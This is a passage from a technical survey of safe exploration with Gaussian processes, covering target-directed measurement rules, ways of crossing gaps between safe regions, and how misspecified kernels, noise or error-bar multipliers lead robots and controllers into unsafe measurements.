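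ITL and VTL make the same choice when there is a single target, but they can differ when there are several. In an example adapted from Hübotter and colleagues, ten places are both measurable and targets. The value of f is almost the same at nine of them, while its value at the tenth is independent of the others and slightly more uncertain. VTL measures one of the nine, because that lowers nine variances at once. ITL measures the tenth, because the nine similar places amount to little more than one unknown quantity.

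In this example, ITL makes the same choice as uncertainty sampling. Whenever A contains all of S, even if it also contains places outside S, σ²(x | A) is zero, so if the noise is equal everywhere, ITL picks the place with the largest σ²(x). Uncertainty sampling is therefore sensible for an agent that wants to learn everything within its reach, but an agent interested in the outside should not include the whole safe region in its targets.

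Neither formula contains a measured value, so if A, S and the kernel are fixed, the agent can plan all its measurements before taking any.

### Readings that are worth more together

ITL and VTL choose one reading at a time without looking ahead. This works well if the gains are submodular, meaning that taking other readings first never increases the gain from a given reading. A classical theorem then guarantees that n readings chosen one by one achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the gain from the best set of n readings.

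For ITL, submodularity holds exactly if f is a GP and A contains all of S, in which case ITL amounts to uncertainty sampling. If the targets lie outside S, submodularity can fail, as it does in the example with the target at 1. A single reading at −0.5 lowers the variance at the target by 0.10. If the agent has already measured at the border, the same reading lowers it by 0.18, because the two values together give a slope. By ITL's measure of information, the reading at −0.5 is worth 0.06 on its own and 0.16 after the border measurement.

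Two safe measurements together can reveal much more about a target than the sum of what each reveals alone. Hübotter and colleagues consider a target that has a correlation of 0.7 with each of two safe places, which are uncorrelated with each other. Without noise, measuring one place gives 0.34 nats of information about the target, while measuring both gives 1.96. An agent that plans only one measurement ahead may miss such a pair and choose a place that is more informative on its own.

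Their theory still applies if submodularity holds only approximately, but the guarantees are weaker. The bound on how much the next reading can reveal then grows by a factor that compares the latest gain with the smallest earlier one. The agent can calculate this factor as it goes.

### How fast the variance at a target falls

The convergence theorem assumes submodular gains, a finite set S, a GP with the correct mean and kernel, and independent Gaussian noise of known variance. It also requires the general information gain γ to grow more slowly than the number of readings. Let γ_A(n) be the most information that n readings from S can provide about f on A. After n readings chosen by ITL or VTL, every target x satisfies

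σ²(x) ≤ η²(x) + C·γ_A(n)/√n.

The term η²(x) is the irreducible uncertainty, and the rest of the bound goes to zero as measurements accumulate. For a target inside S, η² is zero and the bound improves to C′·γ_A(n)/n.

For ITL, the square root arises as follows. All n readings together provide at most γ_A(n) units of information about the targets, and when gains are submodular, the next reading can provide no more than the average, γ_A(n)/n. For each target outside S, measuring some group of at most √n places would bring the variance close to η². Together these places can provide at most √n · γ_A(n)/n = γ_A(n)/√n more units of information, so the current variance can't be far above η².

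The constant C depends on the model and the safe region. For ITL, the proof gives

C = 2v + 2Nv(v + τ²)/λ,

where v is the largest prior variance, N is the number of places in S, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of their kernel matrix. For VTL, the first term also has to be multiplied by the number of targets.

Smooth kernels make λ very small, for the same reason that they make the kernel matrix nearly singular. For eleven safe places spaced a tenth of a lengthscale apart, with v = 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, C is about 440 for the exponential kernel and more than 10¹⁴ for the Gaussian. Even for the exponential kernel with γ_A held at 1, the bound stays above the prior variance until the agent has taken nearly 200,000 readings. The theorem therefore establishes what the variance converges to, but is no use for estimating how many readings a mission needs.

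Hübotter and colleagues conclude from γ_A(n) that convergence is faster when the set of targets is smaller. The printed proof only partly supports this, because only one of its two error terms contains γ_A(n). The other contains the general γ for √n readings, and the last line bounds both terms by the general γ for n readings.

For a fixed function in the kernel's RKHS, the matching error bound holds at every target with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

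|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·[η(x) + √(C·γ_A(n)/√n)],

where β is Chowdhury and Gopalan's multiplier. It grows with γ as the agent takes more readings, so at a place outside S the bound does not settle at B·η(x), the smallest error bar that any method could guarantee with complete knowledge of S.

Hübotter and colleagues also set the GP's noise variance to the true ρ², while Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem requires a value slightly above 1. With ρ², the general form of the multiplier lacks the factor ρ that Chowdhury and Gopalan's version has in front of the square root. For a sensor with ρ = 0.1, the proven error bars are therefore considerably wider than the stated ones.

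### Smooth and rough functions

To see how the kernel affects the choice of measurements, Hübotter and colleagues ran ITL on a square grid of 2,500 places. Under a Gaussian kernel, ITL took some of its first 25 readings outside the target area to learn about trends, even though it could have measured all the targets directly. Under the exponential kernel, it stayed inside the target area, because knowing the targets makes everything around them irrelevant, but it also measured elsewhere when some targets could not be measured directly.

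Over ten runs with the Gaussian kernel, ITL and VTL reduced uncertainty about the targets faster than uncertainty sampling or random choice. Their advantage was similar when all the targets lay outside the sample space, and larger when the targets made up a smaller part of the domain. The functions matched the model in all these tests, so the results don't show how well the methods work when the kernel is wrong.

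### Safe optimisation and the quadcopter

In safe optimisation, the agent looks for the maximum of one function while another determines which settings are safe. Hübotter and colleagues target every setting that could still be both safe and optimal. Some of these are in the certified set and some are outside it, so one rule covers both searching for the maximum and expanding the set. The agent ignores directions in which the maximum cannot lie.

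They prove that the agent stays safe with high probability and eventually finds a setting within ε of the best one in a reachable set. This set contains each place x whose safety value is at least h + β(η(x) + ε), where η(x) is the irreducible uncertainty at x and depends on the places already reached. This uncertainty replaces the Lipschitz constant used in SafeOpt. However, the proof seems to drop a factor of two. The estimate can be too low by βσ, and the agent then subtracts another βσ, so it is guaranteed to certify x only if the safety value exceeds h by at least 2β(η(x) + ε).

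They compared the rules on three simulated tasks:

- **A one-dimensional function:** the same function determines safety and performance, and the agent must expand its safe set a long way to find the maximum.
- **A two-dimensional island:** the agent looks for the best view of a coral reef to the north-east without leaving the island.
- **A quadcopter:** the agent tunes four control parameters so that the aircraft flies to a point two metres above the ground and hovers there, without ever dropping below half a metre.

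ITL and VTL matched or beat the other methods on all three tasks, with a slight advantage for VTL. SafeOpt was slower on the one-dimensional task and the quadcopter, even when the team gave it the true Lipschitz constants. ISE did poorly on the island task because it expands the safe set without regard to the reef. A 2024 extension of ISE that also searches for the maximum did not beat ITL or VTL on any task.

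The quadcopter experiment covered 25 random variations of the aircraft's control errors. With a cautious multiplier of β = 10, ITL and VTL never broke the height limit. A common method that only discourages unsafe settings broke it in 1.6 of the first 50 trials on average. The tasks were small and used kernels that the team chose, and the best choice of targets varied between tasks. Giving more weight to the places most likely to be optimal helped on the island but slowed progress where the safe region was hard to expand.

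### Images as places

The same rules apply to choosing training data for a neural network. Hübotter and colleagues imagine a phone whose image classifier should adapt to its owner's surroundings. The owner's photographs are the targets, and the system cannot measure them because they have no labels. The sample space is a large collection of labelled images, and a measurement means adding one of them to the training data.

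The kernel comes from the network itself. A network turns each image x into a list of numbers φ(x), its learned features, before a final layer converts them into a classification. If the weights of that layer have independent Gaussian priors with variance 1, the output is a GP with kernel

k(x, x') = φ(x)ᵀφ(x').

In the larger of two experiments, the team took a network already trained on ImageNet, a large image collection, and adapted it to ten of the 100 categories in the CIFAR-100 dataset. The system had 100 unlabelled target images. In each of 100 rounds, it drew 1,000 candidates from the labelled images and selected ten. After selecting each image, it updated the variances, which did not require the label, so it became less likely to select near-duplicates of that image.

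| Selection rule | Accuracy after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| ITL | 87.5% |
| Highest total correlation with the targets | 86.0% |
| ITL without updates within a round | 85.4% |
| BADGE, which seeks varied images and ignores the targets | 83.2% |
| Random choice | 82.5% |
| Network's uncertainty times similarity to the targets | 79.2% |

The figures are averages over ten runs, with standard errors of up to 0.7 percentage points. Most of the rules that did not use the targets did worse than random choice. ITL also helped in a smaller experiment with handwritten digits, where the network started with random weights.

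In this application, two images count as close if the network represents them similarly, even if they have few pixels in common. There is no physical border, and a target outside the sample space can be close to images anywhere within it. The correlation also depends on data from ImageNet, where the network learned most of its features before it saw any of the candidates. A rover could similarly use a kernel learned from other terrain, in which two distant slopes with the same kind of rock are more alike than two neighbouring squares.

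Using such a kernel also requires strong assumptions. With a finite list of features, η²(x) is the squared length of the part of φ(x) that no weighted sum of the sampled images' features can reproduce. If the sampled images' features span the feature space, η is zero for every image, including images unlike any in the training data. The kernel also changes whenever the network trains on new images, but the convergence theorems require a fixed kernel.

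A misleading correlation does little harm here, because at worst it wastes a label. Hübotter and colleagues also used the GP only to select images, while the network made the predictions. The accuracies are good evidence that learned features can identify useful training data, but they do not show whether σ(x) is a reliable error bar for an image outside the training set.

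## Safe areas separated by a gap

Safe places can form separate areas. In *GoSafeOpt*, Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023) tuned the controller of a simulated robot arm whose safe settings formed two separate areas, and the best setting was not in the area where the search began. An agent that expands its certified set step by step may never find the second area, because its readings are only weakly correlated with the function's values beyond the gap.

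The methods below for crossing a gap are mainly for choosing settings, since an agent can switch from one setting to another without trying the values in between. A rover must drive between locations, so certifying that the far side of an unsafe strip is safe does not help it unless there is a safe route around the strip.

### How safe a distant place can appear

Li and colleagues prove a limit on how safe a distant place can appear to the model. Suppose the prior mean is 0 and the prior variance is 1. The agent has taken n readings whose squares average at most 1, as they do in normalised data. Let x be a place whose correlation with every measured place lies between 0 and δ, where δ is less than τ/√n. Then the model's probability that x is safe is at most

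Φ( (nδ/τ² − h) / √(1 − nδ²/τ²) ),

where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at most u.

The proof bounds the posterior mean and variance separately. The mean is k(x)ᵀ(K + τ²I)⁻¹y. The vector k(x) has n entries of at most δ, so its length is at most √n·δ. All eigenvalues of K + τ²I are at least τ², so its inverse stretches a vector by a factor of at most 1/τ². The vector of readings y has length at most √n, so the mean is at most the product of these three limits, nδ/τ². By the same reasoning, the variance is at least 1 − nδ²/τ². Combining the highest mean with the lowest variance gives the bound.

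As δ shrinks, the bound approaches Φ(−h), the probability that x is safe before the agent has taken any readings. So unless the prior alone certifies every place, n readings cannot certify anything beyond some distance, however the agent chooses them. With several independent safety functions, the probabilities multiply, which can shorten that distance further.

### Ten readings and a second safe area

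Li and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a function on a line. The agent has ten readings from one safe area, with a noise variance of 0.01. The threshold is 0 and β = 2, so the agent certifies a place only if the probability of safety is at least Φ(2), or 97.7 per cent. With δ = 0.002, the numerator of the bound is 10 × 0.002/0.01 = 2 and the denominator is 0.998, so the bound is almost exactly Φ(2).

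Li and colleagues fitted a Matérn 5/2 kernel to the data and got a lengthscale of about 0.126. This kernel's correlation falls to 0.002 at 4.485 lengthscales, a distance of about 0.56. They report that the second safe area is more than 0.7 away, but the formula they print for the function gives a gap of about 0.67. Both distances are greater than 0.56, so the correlation across the gap is below 0.002 in either case.

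With ten readings, the theorem supports their conclusion that the agent will never explore the second area. With 100 readings and the same lengthscale, the cap rises to 0.72, so the theorem no longer rules out a crossing. The irreducible uncertainty of the Matérn kernel is what keeps the agent out. Even complete knowledge of f in the first area would leave the probability of safety in the second close to 50 per cent. In their plots, further measurements in the first area hardly changed the certified set.

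### Why zero irreducible uncertainty does not close the gap

The Gaussian kernel's zero irreducible uncertainty is consistent with the theorem. The theorem is about a fixed number of readings, while the zero-uncertainty result assumes complete knowledge of the safe area, which requires unlimited readings.

With a threshold of 0 and β = 2, certification requires a correlation δ of about 2τ²/n or more. For the Gaussian kernel, this caps the reach at about

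ℓ·√(2 ln(n/(2τ²))).

With a noise variance of 0.01, the cap is 3.5 lengthscales for ten readings, 5.1 for 10,000 and 6.0 for a million. Reaching ten lengthscales would take at least 10²⁰ readings. The cap grows without limit, as it must when the irreducible uncertainty is zero, but far too slowly to be useful. A more precise sensor raises the cap just as slowly, because the cap depends on n and τ² only through the ratio n/τ².

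The table compares these caps with the reach of an agent that knows f completely on a safe half-line. In the last column, f is one prior standard deviation above the threshold at the border and has no slope or curvature there. All distances are in lengthscales.

| Kernel | Cap with 10 readings | Cap with 10,000 readings | Reach with complete knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3.5 | 5.1 | unlimited |
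| Matérn 5/2 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 0.65 |
| Matérn 3/2 | 4.9 | 9.2 | 0.41 |
| Exponential | 6.2 | 13.1 | 0.11 |

The exponential kernel has the highest caps because its correlation has the longest tail, but it has the shortest reach in the last column. With the rougher kernels, irreducible uncertainty stops the agent well before it reaches the theorem's limit. With the Gaussian kernel, the number of readings and their noise are the obstacle instead.

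### Data from a related task

To cross a wide gap, the agent needs other information about the far side. Li and colleagues use readings from a related task, such as a simulation or an earlier engine of the same type, which they call the source. The source may have data on both sides of the gap, especially if it is a simulation, where nothing can break.

A multi-output GP models both tasks together by treating the task as part of the input, so the kernel also gives the covariance between the source at one place and the target at another. In their main version, the target function is the source function plus a difference:

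f(x) = f_source(x) + r(x).

The two terms on the right are independent GPs with their own kernels. Far from all target readings, the model has no information about r beyond its prior. If the source value at x is known exactly, the model's estimate of f(x) is that value, with the prior standard deviation of r. With β = 2, the agent then certifies x if the source value is at least two of these standard deviations above the threshold, regardless of the gap's width.

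A more flexible version makes each task a weighted mixture of shared functions plus a part of its own, and can be used to calculate how closely the tasks must agree. Suppose both tasks have variance 1, the threshold is 0, and the agent has one noise-free source reading at x and no target readings nearby. If the source value is 1, the agent can certify x as safe only if the correlation between the tasks is at least 0.89. A source value of 2 lowers the requirement to 0.71.

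Li and colleagues tested the method on functions with at least two separate safe areas. The agent had 100 or 250 source readings, started with 10 or 20 target readings and then took 50 or 100 more. The table compares ordinary safe active learning with the main transfer method. The Branin function is a standard test function of two variables.

| Test functions | Safe areas visited without source data | Safe areas visited with source data | Safe measurements without source data | Safe measurements with source data |
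|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, one-dimensional | 1.00 | 1.79 | 99.5% | 98.6% |
| Random, two-dimensional | 1.29 | 2.77 | 95.8% | 97.4% |
| Branin | 1.00 | 2.00 | 100% | 99.9% |

Another method, which used the source data only to learn the GP's parameters in advance, rarely left the first area. It visited 1.22 areas on average in one dimension and 1.07 in two. The agent evidently needs to know where the safe areas are as well as the typical shape of such functions.

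Li and colleagues also used data from two related real engines, with a limit on temperature. The transfer method needed far fewer target measurements than ordinary safe active learning to explore the safe region, but the two methods learned the emissions about equally well. About 6.4 per cent of the transfer method's measurements were unsafe, compared with 4.6 per cent for the ordinary method, although the rule was meant to allow only 2.3 per cent. The more flexible mixture model reached 9 per cent. Li and colleagues suspect that it overfitted at first, because it has many parameters and started with few target measurements.

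Using source data also increases computation time. In the engine test, fitting the mixture model at the last update took over an hour. The main method took 19 seconds because it fits the source part of the model once and reuses the result. The ordinary method took 10 seconds.

### When the source is wrong beyond the gap

The agent can compare the source and target tasks only where it has target readings. Suppose the two tasks agree closely in the first safe area, so the fitted difference r has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the source is 0.5 above the threshold at a place beyond the gap, the lower bound for the target there is 0.3 above the threshold, and the agent certifies the place as safe. If the target is 0.5 below the threshold there, the agent's first measurement at that place is unsafe.

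Readings from the first area could not have revealed this error, because a target that differs from the source only beyond the gap gives exactly the same readings up to that point. Whether the jump is safe depends on the model's assumption that the tasks differ about as much on the far side as on the near side, not on the amount of source data. An agent that jumps also misses the falling readings that would normally warn a gradually expanding agent that it was approaching an unsafe area.

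The tests excluded the most dangerous cases. For the random functions and the Branin function, Li and colleagues kept only pairs of tasks in which each separate safe area of the target overlapped with a safe area of the source, and at least two of these overlaps each covered more than 5 per cent of the space. The results show that the agent can use a helpful source, but give little evidence of how often a misleading source would cause an accident. In another test, Li and colleagues dropped the requirement about separate areas when choosing sources for the Branin function, and three sources worked much better than one.

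The paper does discuss sources that are unrelated to the target everywhere. If the kernel can set the covariance between tasks to zero, the method may fall back to ordinary safe learning. If it can't, the method may model the target poorly. The main version's kernel can't, because its covariance between tasks always equals the source's own kernel. Readings from the first area can in principle reveal that a source is unrelated everywhere, but not a mismatch that exists only beyond the gap.

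### Backup controllers

In some systems, the agent has time to react. If a bad controller setting makes a robot arm drift towards a wall, the agent can switch to another controller before the arm hits it. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses this to try settings that the model cannot certify as safe. The method relies on knowledge of how the system moves instead of knowledge about the far side of the gap.

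GoSafe first runs SafeOpt on the controller settings. It then learns the states, such as positions and speeds, from which each known controller can keep the system safe. It tries uncertified settings only after this step, and switches to a backup controller whenever the system reaches the edge of the states known to be recoverable. If a trial finishes without a switch, the new setting was safe, and the agent can explore the area around it.

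Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe by tuning two parameters of a controller that balances a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to a rotating arm. The agent spent 20 trials on the first area and 100 on learning safe states before it searched elsewhere. It had to interrupt most trials of new settings, but it found a second safe area with a slightly better controller, and the pole never fell. A method that only discourages unsafe settings found a similar controller within 28 trials in one run, with ten failures, and within 18 in another, with seven.

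GoSafe explores the possible states on a grid, which becomes impractical beyond about three dimensions. Sukhija and colleagues avoid this in GoSafeOpt by recording every state the system passes through during a safe trial. If the future depends only on the current state, the controller used in that trial can keep the system safe starting from any of those states, however it got there.

During a risky trial, the agent checks its record at each measurement of the state. It continues from state q only if it has a recorded setting a and state q′ with

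l(a) ≥ L·(‖q − q′‖ + m).

Here l(a) is the lower bound on the safety margin of setting a, L limits how fast the margin can change with the state, and m is the farthest the system can move between two measurements. If the condition fails, the agent switches to the backup with the largest remaining margin. The switch happens in time because the condition held at the previous measurement and the system has moved by at most m since then. For example, with a margin of 0.3, L = 2 and m = 0.05, the system may move up to 0.1 away from a recorded state.

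Sukhija and colleagues compared GoSafeOpt with SafeOpt or a version of it for larger problems.

| Task | Trials | Result of GoSafeOpt | Safe trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm reaching a point | 20 runs of 200 | Found the second area and came within 0.007 of the best value from a grid search | 99.9% |
| Simulated arm following a path | 20 runs of 200 | Clearly better than the SafeOpt version | 100% |
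| Real arm following a path near a wall | 3 runs of 50 | Better than the SafeOpt version | 100% |

The failures in the first task happened during ordinary local exploration, not while the agent was trying uncertified settings. For the real arm, the team could not show that separate safe areas existed, so the better result there may not have involved crossing a gap.

The safety proof for GoSafeOpt needs the usual conditions on the error bars and correct values of L and m. If L or m is too small, the agent may switch too late. A backup can fail if the future depends on something the agent does not measure, such as a motor that has overheated during the trial. The proof also assumes that safety depends on the worst moment of a trial. If the limit is on total energy use instead, two controllers can each stay within it while a trial that switches between them exceeds it. Sukhija and colleagues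 acknowledge that the assumptions are hard to verify in practice. They used a simulator to find suitable ranges for the parameters, then adjusted the parameters in controlled experiments on the arm.

GoSafeOpt can miss the best setting even if every assumption holds. If a good controller moves the arm through unfamiliar states, the agent interrupts it every time. After finding new backups, the agent therefore rechecks the trials it interrupted and may repeat those it would now allow. Backups don't help when harm is immediate or irreversible, such as when a single electrical pulse injures a patient.

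### Known structure

An agent can also use knowledge of the shape of f to cross the gap. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2023) considers problems in which increasing one variable, s, always makes the outcome more dangerous. Its algorithm, M-SafeUCB, also requires s = 0 to be safe for every value of the other variables, x. In one of the paper's tests, s is the push given to a pendulum and x is its starting angle, and the pendulum must not swing past the upright position.

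With this structure, the agent can go around every gap. A strong push may be safe at two starting angles but unsafe at the angles between them. The agent can reduce the push to zero, change the angle and increase the push again. At each angle, M-SafeUCB finds the strongest push that the error bars certify as safe. It then measures at the angle where that push has the largest σ.

The proof shows that after t readings, with high probability, the agent has certified every setting whose safety margin exceeds

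ε = 2β√(8γ/t).

This takes about 210,000 readings for ε = 0.1, a norm bound of 2, noise of scale 0.1, γ = 10 and a permitted failure probability of δ = 0.01. That is still a lot, but the formula does not contain the number of reachable places, unlike the bound for SafeMDP. Losalka and Scarlett also report that SafeOpt could need more than ten times as much computation in their experiments.

If the monotonicity assumption is false, M-SafeUCB's final certified set can include unsafe points, because it includes every s below the highest certified one. A rotating machine, for example, may shake dangerously at a medium speed but run smoothly at a higher one. If the agent certifies the higher speed, it wrongly certifies the medium one too. Measurements at s above zero do not depend on monotonicity, because the algorithm takes them only where the error bars indicate safety. During exploration, the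 assumption that s = 0 is safe matters more. Where the agent cannot certify any positive s, it measures at s = 0 without checking the error bars, so it can cause harm if zero is not safe there.

Losalka and Scarlett also point out that a small safe region can be enough to learn the whole function if f is a combination of finitely many known functions. For instance, three noise-free readings at different points on a line determine a quadratic function everywhere, including across a gap of any width. But if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, readings at 0, −0.5 and −1 give an estimate at x = 2 whose error has a standard deviation of 3. Repeating each reading 10,000 times would reduce this to 0.03, but only if f is quadratic. A function that matches the quadratic throughout the safe region and dips below the threshold at x = 2 would give the same readings.

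## What happens when the assumed correlation is wrong

In the earlier example, an agent takes a single reading of 2 at x = 0, with a noise variance of 0.01 and a threshold of 0. Suppose f is drawn from a GP with a Gaussian kernel and ℓ = 1, but the agent's model uses ℓ = 2. At distance 1, the model gives an estimate of 1.75 with a standard deviation of 0.48. The lower bound is 0.79, which is above the threshold, so the place enters the certified set. The probability that the place is unsafe is 0.013 per cent under the agent's model but 6.6 per cent under the true kernel, about 500 times as high.

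| Assumed ℓ | Lower bound at distance 1 | Stated risk at distance 1 | Certified set ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.71 | 39% | 0.41 |
| 1 (correct) | −0.39 | 6.6% | 0.82 |
| 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.4% | 1.24 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.013% | 1.65 |
| 4 | 1.39 | less than one in a trillion | 3.29 |

The risk is highest at the edge of the certified set, where an expanding agent tends to measure next. With ℓ = 2, the model's estimated risk at the edge is 2.3 per cent, but the true risk is 30 per cent. If the agent survives the visit and keeps ℓ fixed, it underestimates the risk of the next step in the same way.

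A lengthscale that is too short makes the agent too cautious, and as with any overly pessimistic estimate, no accident reveals the error. With ℓ = 0.5, the place at distance 0.5 has a lower bound of −0.39, so the agent may not go there, although the true risk is only 0.013 per cent. The agent can still advance in smaller steps on a continuous line, but on a grid with a spacing of 0.5 and a single seed at 0, it would never leave the seed, because even perfect knowledge of f there gives a lower bound of −0.38 at the next place.

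*Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) reports that safety violations occurred mainly while the algorithm was probing the edge of its safe set. Engineers tuning real machines can reduce violations by using shorter lengthscales, wider error bars or stricter thresholds, but these typically require more measurements.

### What a wrong lengthscale does to the norm

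A larger norm bound B can make up for some errors in the lengthscale, but not for all of them. Take the function exp(−x²/2), which has norm 1 under the Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 1. If the model uses a lengthscale L instead, the Fourier formula for the norm gives

‖f‖² = 1/(L√(2 − L²)) for L below √2.

At L = 1.4, the norm of f is 1.9. For L ≥ √2 it is infinite, so f is outside the model's function space and no value of B satisfies the conditions of the error-bar theorem. Overestimating the lengthscale by 42 per cent is enough to cause this.

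A wrong lengthscale does less harm with Matérn kernels. Under the Matérn 3/2 kernel on a line, making the lengthscale four times too long multiplies the function's norm by at most eight, so the norm stays finite. An engineer whose norm bound of B = 10 was correct for the true lengthscale might then need B = 80.

Fiedler and colleagues tested SafeOpt with Matérn kernels whose lengthscale was four times too long. They ran it 10,000 times on each of 100 random functions, with 20 measurements per run. They used the proven multiplier with the norm that was correct for the true lengthscale. They report safety violations in 12.57 per cent of all runs, but in only 9.43 per cent of runs on the worst function. At least one of these figures must be wrong, since an average can't exceed the worst case. The experiment is therefore evidence that the error causes violations, but not of how often they occur.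 Performance suffered more when the lengthscale was five times too short than when it was four times too long.

### Error bars that are too narrow

Even with the right kernel, the error bars fail if the multiplier β is too small. Fiedler and colleagues first tested the common choice of β = 2 without running a safe algorithm. They generated 100 functions of norm 10 on the interval from −2 to 2, using a Gaussian kernel with a lengthscale of about 0.14. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings, all taken at points between 0 and 1, and checked the error bars on the whole interval.

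On average, f went outside the error bars somewhere in 27 per cent of the data sets, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. Many of these violations probably occurred far from the readings. The model's mean there is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, so any function that rises above 2 or falls below −2 there goes outside the error bars, whatever the readings were. This would also explain why the rate varied so widely.

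They then ran SafeOpt itself on 100 functions of norm 10, again with 10,000 runs per function. The table compares β = 2 with the proven multiplier for three values of B. Performance is the chosen place's margin above the threshold, as a percentage of the greatest possible margin.

| Multiplier | Runs with violations, average | Runs with violations, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
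|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Proven, B = 2.5 (too small) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Proven, B = 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Proven, B = 20 (too large) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |

The proven multiplier allowed a failure probability of 1 per cent. With B = 2.5, the average failure rate across functions was below that, but the guarantee is meant to hold for each function separately, and the worst function's failure rate was 13 times the limit. The low average does not help an engineer whose only machine resembles the worst function.

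These tests were mild in one respect, because the team gave SafeOpt a valid Lipschitz constant, calculated from the true function, to use in extending its certified set. SafeOpt could therefore certify an unsafe place only if its lower bound was already too high somewhere inside that set. An agent that certifies places directly from the GP also relies on the error bars being correct at the new places.

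A heuristic multiplier does not always lead to violations. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) compared algorithms in simulations with one, two and three controller parameters, with 100 runs per experiment. None of the runs broke the safety limit, including those of SafeOpt-MC, a SafeOpt variant for several constraints. The paper cautions that SafeOpt-MC's safety depends on the kernel and its parameters.

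Engineers rarely know enough to derive a valid B, so *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) proposes estimating the norm of f from data. The method fits functions to more and more noise-free readings and calculates the norm of each fit. These norms never exceed the norm of f, and for sufficiently smooth functions they approach it at a predictable rate, so a curve fitted to them can estimate the norm of f.

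The method requires safe access to the whole domain. This is realistic when the function is a computer program, such as a controller that engineers want to replace with a faster approximation. An agent confined to S could estimate only the norm of the part of f inside S.

### Too much smoothness

With a single reading, an error in the assumed smoothness looks the same as an error in the lengthscale. The Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 1 gives a risk of 0.013 per cent at distance 0.5, low enough to certify the place as safe. If f is actually drawn from a GP with the exponential kernel and the same lengthscale, the risk is 6.6 per cent, as in the example that opened this section.

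With more readings, the smoother model also extrapolates trends. In the earlier example with rising readings of 1.5 at −0.5 and 2 at 0, the Gaussian kernel certifies the place at distance 1 with a calculated risk of 1.8 per cent. If the true kernel is Matérn 3/2, the risk is 13 per cent. The rising readings are weaker evidence than the Gaussian kernel implies, because the slope of a Matérn 3/2 function can change abruptly.

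According to Karvonen and Oates, Matérn kernels can also produce error bars that are too narrow, but the problem is much less severe than with the Gaussian kernel, and fitting the parameters to data often fixes it. This fix assumes data from the area in question, which a safe agent doesn't have outside S.

Experiments on this kind of error are reassuring but limited. Fiedler and colleagues generated functions with a Matérn 3/2 kernel and modelled them with a Gaussian kernel of the same lengthscale. Performance hardly changed, which they attribute to the correct lengthscale. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) describes a similar test in which another safe algorithm explored without violations despite a wrong kernel, but it offers no theoretical guarantee for this case. Both tests used artificial functions without sudden breaks.

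### Correlation that breaks at the border

A kernel can be correct throughout S and still be wrong outside it. Suppose the true covariance between any point in S and any point outside it is c times the kernel's value, while the covariances within each side match the kernel. This is a valid model for every c from −1 to 1. If c = 1, the kernel is correct everywhere, and if c = 0, the two sides are uncorrelated. When c is below 1, f typically jumps at the border.

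If the agent takes its single reading of 2 at the border, the usual model with ℓ = 1 certifies the place 0.5 beyond it. The risk there depends strongly on c:

| c | True risk at distance 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 0 | 50% |

More readings from S make the overconfidence worse. If the agent knew f everywhere in S, the true variance at an outside place would be

1 − c²(1 − η²),

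where η² is the irreducible uncertainty that the agent's model calculates. Under the Gaussian kernel on a line, η² is zero, so the model claims to know f exactly. With c = 0.9, the true standard deviation is 0.44.

The lengthscale can also change at the border, for example where a smooth plain gives way to a field of boulders. If the true lengthscale halves beyond the border, a place at distance 0.5 has the correlation that the model assigns to distance 1. Its risk is then 6.6 per cent instead of 0.013 per cent.

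Even an agent that expands its explored area gradually gets no warning of a cliff, because its readings don't fall beforehand. The Mars rover's model can predict the height one metre ahead with a standard deviation of about 4 centimetres. A ledge one metre higher than predicted would therefore be an error of about 25 standard deviations, which is practically impossible under the model.

### Wrong noise

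If the agent underestimates the noise in its sensor, it trusts individual readings too much. In the example with ℓ = 1, assuming a noise standard deviation of 0.1 gives a risk of 0.013 per cent at distance 0.5. If the true standard deviation is 0.5, the risk is 1.1 per cent, and if it is 1, the risk is 13 per cent.

The agent can detect a wrong assumption about the noise level without leaving S by measuring several times at one place and seeing how much the readings vary. Overestimating the noise mostly delays the agent, because the error bars shrink more slowly than they should.

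Errors shared by several readings are harder to find. If a sensor reads 0.5 too high everywhere, repeated readings agree with one another, and their average converges to a value 0.5 too high. The model's standard deviation still falls towards zero, so the agent may confidently certify as safe places where f is as low as −0.5. Sensor drift has a similar effect. If 100 readings at a place share an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in their average has a standard deviation of at least 0.1, but a model that treats the errors as independent would calculate about 0.01. To find such errors, the agent needs an independent reference, such as a second sensor or a place where the true value is known.

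### Fitting the kernel to the readings

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, says that safety depends heavily on the kernel's parameters, such as the lengthscale, and that a 2019 study reported violations caused by wrong ones. Many safe methods therefore fix the parameters in advance instead of estimating them from data, but the review adds that it is not always clear how to determine them for a truly unknown function.

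The usual way to fit them is maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters under which the observed readings are most probable. For noise-free readings y and a prior mean of zero, this means minimising

yᵀK⁻¹y + log det K.

The first term penalises a poor fit to the data. The second penalises complexity and favours long lengthscales, which imply that the readings are nearly identical.

Karvonen and Oates (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed*, prove that estimating the lengthscale by maximum likelihood can fail. If all the readings differ from the prior mean by the same constant, the estimate is infinite, even with only two readings. The model then predicts that constant offset everywhere, with zero variance. The theorem covers Matérn kernels and others whose spectral density falls at a similar rate.

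A calculation with two readings shows why. If their values are y₁ and y₂ and their correlation under the model is r, the quantity to minimise is

(y₁ − y₂)²/(2(1 − r)) + (y₁ + y₂)²/(2(1 + r)) + log(1 − r²).

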